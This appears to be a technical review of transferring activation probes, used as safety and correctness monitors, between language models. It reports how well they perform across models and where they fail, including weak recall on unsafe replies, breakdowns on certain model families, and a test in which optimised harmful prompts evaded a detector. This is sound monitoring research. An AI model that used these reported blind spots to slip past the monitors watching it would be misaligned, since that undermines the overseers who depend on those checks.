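The table gives AUROC for some of the tasks. The ordinary probe reads one layer, four fifths of the way through the model. The trivia rows use the two-option questions.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Direct transfer | Calibrated transfer | Preserved above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 89.4% | 89.1% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 59% |
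| Correct option, MMLU | 94.8% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Correct option, SciQ | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 96.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 86.4% | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 88.6% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 90% |
| Correct solution, MATH | 77.9% | 81.8% | 75.2% | 78.0% | 88% |

The last column compares calibrated transfer with the anchored same-model probe after subtracting the 50% that guessing would achieve. For BeaverTails, this gives

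(86.4 − 50) / (94.9 − 50) = 36.4 / 44.9 = 81%

Dividing 86.4 by 94.9 directly would give 91%, but a probe that guessed would then appear to preserve 53%.

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes preserve at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. This holds for each task's average, which is 99.1% for the chosen option, 90.7% for the correct option, 85.0% for safety and 88.1% for maths. It doesn't hold for some individual datasets, such as BeaverTails (81%) and TruthfulQA (59%).

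Anchoring reduces performance little when a probe is trained and tested on the same model. On maths it raised AUROC by 3.9 points, perhaps because the anchored probe uses every layer. As a result, a frozen probe from another model predicted correct solutions about as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target's own labels. Some of this success may come from detecting which problems are hard, and the same may be true of ACT-ViT.

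Calibration helped most on BeaverTails, where it added 5.3 points. The standard error of the calibrated result is 4.6 points over three runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, anchors raised the trivia average from 48.0% with raw transfer to 94.0%, the mean of 99.3% for the chosen option and 88.7% for the correct one. The lowest result was 62.9%, for the correct option on TruthfulQA when the probe moved from Mistral to Llama.

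### Recall at 10% false positives

A monitor has to work at a particular threshold, where the losses are larger. The next table gives the share of unsafe replies that each probe caught at the threshold where it falsely flagged 10% of safe ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Direct transfer | Calibrated transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
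| Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

On BeaverTails, a calibrated probe transferred from another model missed 36.5% of unsafe replies, twice as many as the anchored same-model probe. If 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, the transferred probe would catch about 32 of them and falsely flag 95 safe ones. On trivia, recall for the correct option stayed high for SciQ (98.4% after calibration) but was only 34.0% for TruthfulQA.

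These figures use a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the target. The source model's threshold could give a different rate there, so the probe's owner would need some replies from the target to set a new threshold. Unlabelled replies would give a fair approximation of it if nearly all are safe.

### Weak target models

Most of the poor trivia results involve TruthfulQA, and the worst target was Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 46.4% on it, slightly worse than guessing. Calibration can't fix this, because none of the five probes worked. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well, so the model's activations contain the information.

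Bakker and Louizos attribute the gap on TruthfulQA mainly to this model. But direct transfer to the other five targets averages about 78%, well below the same-model mean of 89.1%, so something else must also be limiting transfer on these questions.

Transferred probes may mostly detect which option the model prefers. If the two letters are correct equally often, a probe that read only the model's chosen letter would have an AUROC for the correct letter equal to the model's accuracy. The six models' mean accuracy is 68.8% on TruthfulQA, 87.4% on MMLU and 95.8% on SciQ, and direct transfer scored 72.5%, 95.9% and 99.2%. The transfer scores follow the same order as the accuracies, and a probe that also read how strongly the model preferred its answer could score higher than the accuracy. Same-model probes on TruthfulQA must use additional information, which may not transfer.

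This explanation fits a result from Bakker and Louizos. Across 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, the target's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it had a rank correlation of 0.98. A direct test would score the transferred probes only on questions that the target gets wrong, where a probe that follows the target's preference would tend to rank the wrong option first.

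Transfer between Llama models of different sizes shows the same pattern. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two-option MMLU questions from all subjects and transferred them between the models without calibration.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.2% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.5% | 76.0% | 96.0% |

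The 1B model's probe reached 94.8% on the 70B model, only 1.2 points below the 70B model's own probe and far above its score on the 1B model itself. A developer could therefore do the labelling and training on a small, inexpensive model. But probes from the larger models did no better than guessing on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that these probes may rely on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

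### Safety and maths on new model families

Bakker and Louizos also tested the finished probes on three models outside the six-model pool. Trivia probes transferred well to all three, with 90.2% to 94.4% for the correct option, but safety probes did not. For comparison, the table includes anchored probes trained on each target model, and gives standard errors for the transferred probes.

| Target | Dataset | Probe trained on the target | Transferred probe | Unsafe replies |
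|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 95.1% | 79.2% ± 3.0 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 89.6% | 87.6% ± 1.4 | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 85.6% | 63.0% ± 7.5 | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 86.9% | 72.6% ± 11.4 | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 85.2% | 57.5% ± 12.6 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 73.1% | 66.9% ± 3.8 | 10.3% |

The BeaverTails figures are very imprecise because these models rarely produce unsafe replies. A test set of 200 replies has about two unsafe ones for OLMo-3, three for GPT-OSS and ten for Gemma-3, and one of the three OLMo-3 test sets has none. This rarity can't explain all of the shortfall in transfer, because Toxic-chat has around 20 unsafe replies per test set and transfer to Gemma-3 still fell 14 points short of a probe trained on that model.

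Maths on GPT-OSS-20B is a clearer failure. The transferred probe scored 52.4%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS scored about 78.5%. A linear probe can therefore use the information in GPT-OSS, but not with the weights learned on the four other models. Trivia probes reached 94.4% on the same model, so the problem is specific to maths.

GPT-OSS is the only model in the maths test that uses a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences. Another difference is that GPT-OSS ran in a mode where it reasons before answering, so its first 128 tokens may come from an earlier stage of the work than the other models' do. The anchors, which are MATH problems run through the same model, would not correct for that.

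It would be useful to predict such failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos tested whether transfer works better when the distances between anchors are similar in both models. The correlation between this similarity and the probes' success was only 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the measure of success, and on Toxic-chat alone one correlation was close to zero. For now, checking whether a transferred probe works requires labelled examples from the target.

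### Changing the data as well as the model

A company may want to monitor a private model on private data with a probe that someone else trained on a public model and public data. Bakker and Louizos simulated this by changing both the dataset and the model at once while keeping the anchors from the original dataset. The last column uses source calibration.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
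|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA → SciQ | 74.9% | 88.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH → GSM8K (simpler maths problems) | 63.0% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 83.9% | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 72.7% | 70.2% | 65.1% |

In the first two rows, the anchored probe did better on a new model than the ordinary probe did on the model it was trained on. So anchors can also help when the data changes, although they didn't in the last row. Poor coverage may be part of the reason, since Toxic-chat conversations lie further from the nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails texts do from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. Drawing half the anchors from each dataset doesn't always help. In a variant of the method that averages each anchor's activations over the model's reply, it lowered the mean calibrated AUROC for the two safety directions from 75.0% to 70.4%.

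Changing the prompt's wording affected transferred probes less than same-model ones. With a shorter trivia prompt, AUROC for the correct option fell by 11.1 points for ordinary probes and 8.1 points for anchored probes on the same model, but changed by only 1.1 points for calibrated transfer. Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones when the model was updated.

### Matching anchors by geometry alone

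Relative representations use paired inputs, since every model processes the same anchors. Bakker and Louizos tested how much knowing the pairs matters. They computed the distances among 600 anchors in each of two models, shuffled one model's anchors to hide the pairs, and searched for the matching that made the two tables of distances agree best. This is close to the problem vec2vec solves for text embeddings, but easier, because every anchor has an exact counterpart.

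The search matched 20.7% of anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matchings. Safety probes averaged 79.0% AUROC when applied through the recovered matching, compared with 83.2% with the true pairs and 54.8% with random pairs. Many of the wrong matches must therefore have paired anchors that play similar roles.

Results vary widely around this average. On Toxic-chat, the search matched 46.8% of anchors between models of the same family but only 5.3% between families. Probes moved between families scored 68.8% with the recovered matching and 84.6% with the true one. On BeaverTails, the search matched 10.3% of anchors between families, but probes scored about the same with the recovered matching (78.9%) as with the true one (78.4%). The internal geometry of different model families is thus similar enough to recover some pairs without knowing any in advance. Known pairs are still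 much more reliable, and using them only requires running the anchors through each model once.

### Output probabilities as a shared signal

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, present LADE, which detects harmful requests from the probabilities a model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply, rather than from internal activations. On a reference model, they select the 500 tokens whose average probability differs most between harmful and harmless requests, then find the corresponding tokens in each target model's vocabulary. The target also processes a set of known harmful requests, which play a role similar to anchors. LADE blocks a new request if its 500 probabilities are close to those of the five most similar known harmful requests. Across all 36 combinations of six reference and target models, accuracy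 averaged 96.6%. The signal seems to come from safety training, since accuracy was 68% on the base version of Gemma-7B and 94% on the instruction-tuned version. Some models also produce similar probabilities for harmless requests, and on Mistral-7B LADE blocked 82 of 500 ordinary instructions. When Lee and colleagues optimised harmful prompts to evade it, LADE caught only 24 of 50, though this was more than any of the four separate safety classifiers they attacked in the same way. The method suits properties that affect the first token of a reply, such as an inclination to refuse, but it has no obvious way to detect an error halfway through a long answer.

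## Fitted maps between models: stitching, canonical spaces and quotients

Relative representations use paired inputs to give two models a common set of reference points. A more direct approach is to use the same pairs to fit a function that maps the target model's activations to the source model's, then apply the source probe to the result. The fit needs no labels, unlike ACT-ViT's adapters, and it uses known pairs, which vec2vec does not have.

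### Least squares and rotations

Let a_i be the source model's activation for text i, and b_i the target model's activation for the same text. A linear map is a matrix M. Least squares chooses the M that minimises

sum over texts of |M b_i − a_i|²

Researchers usually subtract each model's mean first or add a constant vector to the map, which makes it affine. The source probe then scores a new target activation b as w·(Mb). This equals (Mᵀw)·b, so we can compute the weights Mᵀw once and use them as an ordinary linear probe on the target.

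A Procrustes fit minimises the same sum but allows only orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection). We add up the products a_i b_iᵀ to get a matrix N and take its singular value decomposition, N = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches the axes. Dropping S gives the solution, M = UVᵀ.

Suppose model A represents each text with two values, the first of which stores a concept. Model B stores the same values in the opposite order and doubles the one for the concept. We fit both maps on the first two texts in the table and test them on the other two.

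| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | B after least squares | B after Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, concept present | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Paired, concept absent | (−1, 0.5) | (0.5, −2) | (−1, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| New, concept present | (1, −0.5) | (−0.5, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| New, concept absent | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.5, −2) | (−1, −0.5) | (−2, −0.5) |

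Without a map, A's probe (1, 0) has an AUROC of 50% on B. Least squares sends (p, q) to (0.5q, p) and recovers A's activations exactly. Procrustes sends (p, q) to (q, p) but can't undo the doubling, so the probe's scores are twice as large as they should be. AUROC is still 100%, but any nonzero threshold chosen on A would be off by a factor of two.

Two pairs are enough to determine the matrix in two dimensions. For two models of width 4,096, the matrix has almost 17 million weights, and least squares needs at least 4,096 texts to determine them. With fewer texts, infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which gives a single solution and reduces overfitting. An orthogonal matrix has about half as many free parameters and can't amplify noise, but the two models must first have the same width.

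### Stitching two models of one family

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted affine maps between small and large models from the same family. In model stitching, the early layers of one model process a text, a map converts the activation, and the later layers of another model finish the prediction. The paper fitted the maps in both directions together. The loss was the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty for changes to an activation after mapping it to the other model and back. The maps connected layers whose activations correlated well, such as layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 4 of Pythia-160M.

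The table gives next-token prediction loss (lower is better). The round trip maps an activation into the other model's space and back before the original model continues.

| Starts in → finishes in | Finishing model alone | Stitched | Finishing model after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-160M → Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
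| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Both stitched Pythia models predict worse than either Pythia model does alone. The round trips look much better, but the maps were trained directly to do well on them, and two maps can undo each other even if neither is accurate.

Probes seem to tolerate these errors. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M, then applied them unchanged to Pythia-160M activations that had been mapped into Pythia-70M's activation space. The transferred probes' average accuracy over eight binary classification datasets was similar to that of probes trained on Pythia-160M. A probe uses only one direction, while next-token prediction depends on many, so a map can preserve the probe's direction and still harm prediction.

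In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers also used the maps to transfer steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked well in the other model for some languages and poorly for the rest. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and training data, which makes mapping between them easier than mapping between models from different developers.

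Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, also transferred steering interventions from one model to another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, describe this method as fitting a map between a single pair of layers and judging it by its effect on behaviour. For example, Oozeer and colleagues replaced an activation with its mapped reconstruction and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. This test is stricter than a probe because an error in any direction the model uses can affect its predictions.

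### One canonical direction from several models

A map between two models must be refitted for each new pair. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) instead derives one direction from several source models that any new model can use. Its anchor coordinate space (ACS) describes a vector by its cosines with 300 anchors, much like a relative representation. The anchors' mean activation is subtracted first, so a constant offset between two models doesn't change the coordinates.

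The procedure has four steps:

1. In each source model, subtract the mean activation of 100 negative examples from that of 100 positive ones. The result is the model's direction for the property, such as sentiment.
2. Compute the direction's cosine with each centred anchor, which gives 300 numbers.
3. Average these numbers over the source models. Kim and Han call the average the canonical direction.
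4. In the new model, multiply each centred and normalised anchor by its number in the canonical direction and add up the results. This gives a vector of the new model's width.

With a single source model, steps 2 and 4 together multiply its direction by a matrix, the sum of the outer products of paired anchors after each anchor is centred and normalised. A Procrustes fit starts from the same kind of matrix but removes its stretch. ACS keeps the stretch, so the reconstructed direction leans towards the directions along which the anchors vary most. The reconstructed direction also lies in the space spanned by the 300 centred anchors, which has at most 299 dimensions, so anything outside that space is lost.

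Kim and Han used this vector for steering and raised a model's refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points. For detection, they trained logistic regression on the source models' 300 cosines and applied it to the new model's cosines. Each of five families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma) was the held-out target once. Excluding Gemma as a target, one classifier identified which of ten properties a prompt belonged to 83% of the time, and separate two-way classifiers averaged 95% AUROC. The table gives two-way AUROC for some of the properties and shows how much worse Gemma did.

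| Property | Positive and negative examples | Mean of the four families | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths problems, other exam questions | 100% | 97% |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments, news articles | 100% | 93% |
| Factual questions | Knowledge test, opinion survey | 100% | 83% |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests from one dataset | 95% | 80% |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative reviews from one dataset | 88% | 61% |
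| Emotion | Angry and joyful texts from one dataset | 77% | 59% |

In the first three rows, the positive and negative examples come from different datasets, so a classifier can separate them by topic or style. The sentiment and emotion results better show how a subtle property transfers, although sycophancy, whose examples also come from a single dataset, reached 100%.

Gemma's directions in ACS agreed poorly with those of the other four families, with an average cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.79 among those four. On the ten-way task, the classifier recognised only 1% of Gemma's maths prompts, although the two-way AUROC for maths was 97%. The ranking therefore still worked on Gemma, but the comparison between the ten classes failed. A shift in Gemma's cosines could cause this, just as a shift in scores makes a fixed threshold fail.

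The method also relies on labels more than it seems to. For each model, Kim and Han chose the layer whose directions agreed best with those of the other families. Computing this agreement requires labelled examples from the target too, even if nothing is trained on them.

### Mapping many layers to many

Stitching and ACS both read one layer per model, and someone has to choose it. Sudakov and colleagues learn the correspondence between layers along with the map. Their method, MATCHA, takes the activations of all the target model's layers at the last token of a prompt and predicts those of all the source model's layers. (The paper calls the model that owns the probe the target, the reverse of the usage here.)

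For each source layer, MATCHA computes input-dependent weights over the target's layers that are positive and sum to 1. The weighted average of the target's activations then passes through one matrix and a small neural network, which all layers share. Because the weights vary with the input and the network is non-linear, we can't fold this map into the probe as we did with M.

Sudakov and colleagues trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about a thousand conversations, some of them to choose settings. The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each source layer draws on several neighbouring target layers. Keeping only the strongest layer made the reconstruction substantially worse.

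To test whether probes transfer, they trained linear probes on the source model's activations to detect wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, then applied the probes to mapped activations. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

| Map | Models of similar size | Small model's probe on a larger model | Large model's probe on a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression between layers at the same relative depth | 58.9% | 60.5% | 60.1% |
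| MATCHA's feature map with layers fixed by relative depth | 64.6% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| MATCHA | 68.3% | 65.8% | 69.3% |

Learning the layers raised AUROC by 0.4 to 3.7 points, but the absolute figures are still low. For comparison, the linear probes in the ACT-ViT experiments averaged 82.5% on their own models, although those models were mostly larger and TriviaQA was only one of five datasets.

A better map might not close this gap, because even with a perfect map the probe would still predict the source model's mistakes. This may be why MATCHA does much better when tested on matching activations. Between models of similar size, the mapped activation's nearest neighbour was the correct one 83% of the time.

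### Subspace alignment for vision-language models

Duan, Kong and colleagues transfer detectors between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, train a small neural network to detect when a model is about to name an object that isn't in the picture. Their alignment method, ComnHallu, uses no paired inputs. It centres and normalises each model's activations and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. If the columns of K_A are these directions for the source and the columns of K_B those for the target, the detector receives

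source: K_Aᵀ a

target: K_Aᵀ K_B K_Bᵀ b

The product K_B K_Bᵀ removes everything in b outside the target's own 64 directions, and what remains is read in the source's coordinates. This is the subspace alignment that Ganin and colleagues compared with their adversary. It does not rotate one model's basis onto another's.

The problem appears in the first section's example, where model A varies most along (1, 0) and model B along (0, 1). If we keep one direction from each, the target's features are all 0, because the two directions are perpendicular. If we keep both directions, K_B K_Bᵀ changes nothing, and A's probe stays at 50% on B.

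ComnHallu can therefore work only if the models already share much of their basis. This is plausible for the three main models, MiniGPT-4, Llava-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, which all build on Llama. Duan and colleagues report that detectors transferred poorly without alignment and much better with it, even when the images also changed. Part of the gain may come from centring and normalisation, since Duan and colleagues carried over a fixed threshold.

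They also moved the detector from MiniGPT-4 to two models that aren't built on Llama. When the detector rejected suspect words, the share of captions that mention a non-existent object fell from 12.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 13.2% to 3.2% for InternVL-2.5. This is indirect evidence, because the rate can also fall if the intervention makes captions mention fewer objects. Qwen2-VL has a different width from MiniGPT-4, which makes the product K_Aᵀ K_B undefined, so the experiment must have included a step that the formula omits.

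### Why linear probes survive a change of basis

The methods so far assume that a linear map is the right kind. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives this from the last step of a language model, the readout, which multiplies the final activation h by a matrix Λ to get a score for every possible next token.

Suppose two models of equal width give the same scores for every input, so Λ′h′ = Λh. If different activations always give different scores within each model, we can undo Λ′ to write h′ as a fixed matrix times h, and undo Λ to recover h from h′. The two models' final activations are therefore related by an invertible matrix, provided that the activations span the whole space. If the readout also adds a constant for each token, these constants can compensate for a shift in the activations, so the relation becomes affine.

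An affine change of coordinates doesn't alter the information in an activation, so Lee and Kondor argue that after any such change, a family of probes should still contain one that gives every input the same score as before. They also argue that the family should be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. Otherwise a powerful probe could learn the task by itself, and its success would reveal little about the model.

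They prove that only polynomials up to a fixed degree pass both tests. In one dimension, for example, if a family contains x², shifting x by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, and shifting by −1 gives x² − 2x + 1. The family must then also contain x and the constant 1, and adding these completes it. If a family contains sin x, rescaling gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions is enough.

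Linear probes with a constant b are the family of degree 1. Probes restricted to ten chosen coordinates fail the first test, because a rotation spreads those coordinates over all the others. Neural networks of a fixed size fail the second test, because the sum of two of them is generally a larger network. The theorem excludes the last two kinds of probe by definition and doesn't show that they transfer badly in practice.

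Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which matter when a property depends on a combination. For instance, a verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural. On Pythia-410M, Lee and Kondor combined scores from linear probes at the two words. A linear combination had an AUROC of 75.5%. A full quadratic one reached 87.2% but overfitted, and one built on a single product of two linear scores reached 95.5%. On raw activations of width 4,096, a full quadratic probe would have about 8.4 million coefficients.

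The derivation is exact only for the final layer of models with identical outputs. Most probes read middle layers, and Llama and Mistral don't give identical outputs. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models that nearly agree, and say that middle layers may have other symmetries. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try linear maps between unrelated models, but it doesn't guarantee that they work.

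### What the quotient keeps and discards

A linear probe uses only part of an activation. Suppose a bank has two probes with weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3) both get the scores 2 and 3, since both probes give the third coordinate zero weight. Lee and Kondor treat two activations as the same if every probe in the bank gives them equal scores. The resulting space is the probe-visible quotient, which in this example consists of the first two coordinates.

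In practice, they stack the probes' weights into a matrix W and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that affect the probes' scores. With 11 independent probes, the quotient has 11 dimensions instead of several thousand. If two models' probe banks give the same scores on the same texts, their quotients are equivalent up to an invertible linear map, however much the rest of the activations differs. Nearly identical probes add a direction that the bank can barely measure, and small errors in the map then become large.

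The quotient also preserves some probes that nobody trained. It fully preserves a probe with weights (0, 1, 0), because those weights are the difference between the two probes above, but it removes everything that a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads. Lee and Kondor measure the fraction of a new probe's direction that lies inside the bank's span and use it to flag unsupported transfers.

The quotient doesn't make the bank's own probes more accurate. Least squares fits each output separately, so predicting the source's whole activation and then applying w gives the same score as predicting w·a directly. The same holds for ridge regression if both fits use the same penalty. Lee and Kondor found that the quotient and the full map had identical AUROC for probes in the bank, 93.8% for toxicity and 97.2% for sentiment on Mistral.

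### From Qwen to Mistral without labels

In the main test, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and aligned other models with it by ridge regression on paired activations. They used labels from the targets only to evaluate the result. As a control, they fitted a map from a network with random weights. The table gives AUROC for the five main concepts.

| Concept | Qwen2.5-7B's own probe | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
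|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 97.6% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 58.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 97.4% | 92.6% | 66.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful content | 79.1% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 63.2% |
| Sentiment | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 51.1% |
| Moderation | 89.0% | 85.7% | 82.0% | 51.2% |

The sentiment probe transferred to Mistral almost without loss, while the jailbreaking probe kept only about a third of its advantage over guessing. On harmful content, Mistral scored 77.3%, but the random network scored 63.2%. A map can extract some of the signal from surface features of the text, so not all of Mistral's score is evidence of shared representations.

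On toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target. But both are properties of the text, so one could also train a new probe on Mistral using Qwen's full set of labels.

Lee and Kondor also used the transferred bank to choose the safest of eight replies to each prompt. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. After this selection, 5% to 6% of harmless prompts received a refusal.

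In a separate test, Lee and Kondor left three concepts out of the bank. On Mistral, the AUROC for privacy violations was 67.7% through the quotient and 92.9% through a full map. For sexually explicit content, the figures were 77.7% and 90.3%. Lee and Kondor see the quotient's lower scores as an advantage, because the full map gives no sign that these concepts lack support from the bank. They define a "silent failure" as a concept with little support that still reaches an AUROC of at least 75% on all three target models through the full map. With the full bank, 5 of 21 concepts met this definition.

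The name is misleading, since the transferred probe worked in each of these cases. Their synthetic test has the same problem. Both artificial models contained eight shared concept dimensions, and the bank covered five. The full map transferred a concept outside the bank with 98.9% accuracy, while the quotient scored 51.9%. A low fraction inside the span means that the bank offers no evidence about a concept, not that the full map is wrong about it. To show that the warning is useful, an experiment would need concepts on which the full map fails and the fraction predicts the failure.

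The synthetic test also bears on ComnHallu, because Lee and Kondor tried keeping the directions of greatest variance, as ComnHallu does. Accuracy for concepts in the bank fell from 99.6% to 57.3% when they added 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation, so a high-variance direction doesn't necessarily contain what a probe needs.

### Discarding unused directions and hiding the model

An adversary removes information that reveals which model a representation came from, even if a probe uses it, whereas the quotient removes information that no probe in the bank uses, whether or not it reveals the model.

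The two cases from the section on erasure show the difference. In the offset case, a bank with the probe (0, 1) discards the first coordinate, so the quotient happens to hide the model's identity completely. With unequal rates, a bank with the probe (1, 0) keeps the first coordinate because the probe uses it, even though it also reveals the model's identity.

The quotient therefore can't damage a probe already in the bank, and it doesn't cause the threshold errors that full invariance forces when rates differ. It also doesn't protect against a probe that relies on the model's identity, since it keeps every direction such a probe reads. The regression on paired activations, not the quotient, aligns the two models' bases, so without pairs they would remain as unrelated as before.

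If someone thinks of a new concept later, the quotient's owner can add a probe for it to the bank and refit the regression from stored activations. An encoder trained against an adversary may have permanently removed that concept, and there is no simple way to check from its features.

### A negative result on small models

An independent researcher published a less encouraging test online, using six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. It first measured how similarly two models arrange the same 10,000 texts, on a scale where 0 means no relation. Across families, the best pair of layers reached only 0.18 to 0.22, compared with 0.91 for two Llama models. None of 500 random shufflings of the texts produced similarity as high as the cross-family values, so this weak similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

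The researcher then fitted linear maps on the 10,000 texts and moved probes between two pairs of models. The table gives the accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 97% | 71% |
| Toxic or harmless | 74% | 64% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | about 75% at best | about 50% |

The Llama results agree with those of Chen and colleagues on models from one family. The sentiment result for Gemma and Qwen seems to contradict Lee and Kondor, whose sentiment probe reached 97.2% AUROC on Mistral.

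The choice of Gemma may explain much of this. The researcher tested probes on only one pair of models from different families, and that pair included Gemma, which two other groups (Kim and Han, and Sudakov and colleagues) found unusually hard to align. Kim and Han used the same collection of film reviews for sentiment, and their AUROC was 61% for Gemma and averaged 88% for the other four families. But Gemma can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity between Llama and Pythia was just as low.

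The measure also matters, because a map that shifts every score by the same amount can lower the researcher's accuracy figures but not Lee and Kondor's AUROC. Lee and Kondor also used larger, instruction-tuned models, which may represent sentiment more clearly.

The map between Gemma and Qwen may also have been fitted badly. It has about 3.5 million weights, and when the researcher fitted it on the news texts instead of general text, accuracy on the news task fell from 71% to 50%. Fitting on texts from the task should normally improve accuracy, so overfitting is a likely cause. Repeating the test on Llama and Qwen, with AUROC alongside accuracy and a stronger penalty on the weights, would help separate these explanations.

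## Successor models and models without a readable signal

The amount of alignment a probe needs depends on how the target model relates to the source. If the target descends from the source, it inherits much of the source's basis, so the probe may work without alignment. If the target's activations don't encode the property in a readable form, neither adversarial training nor a fitted map can make the probe work.

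### Probes on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own chat model, trained from the same base. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by training the base on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

The training prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a safe question about a Python process and an unsafe one about a person. The probe's input was the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens, and the test prompts were of a type not used in training. The table gives AUROC for the base model's probe applied to the successor ("transferred") and for a probe trained on the successor ("own").

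| Base model | Base model's probe on the base | Distilled, transferred | Distilled, own | Chat, transferred | Chat, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 94.8% |

The probes lost at most 1.1 points when moved to a successor model, and often improved. The successors' own probes scored 2.0 points higher on average than the transferred ones, because safe and unsafe prompts are slightly easier to separate in these models.

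Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The base models' probes scored only 67% to 84%. Transfer again left these scores about the same or raised them, but on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the transferred probes scored about 6 points lower than the models' own. A classifier that read only the characters of the prompt reached 64%, so some of the probes may get much of their OR-Bench score from alarming language.

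### How a direction can rotate while the probe keeps working

Tsatsos also compared each model's safety direction, which runs from the mean activation of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 31° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models, but the probes still worked.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. In the base model, unsafe prompts scatter around (1, 0) and safe ones around (−1, 0). The scatter is the same in every direction, and its width is chosen so that the probe w = (1, 0) has an AUROC of 90%.

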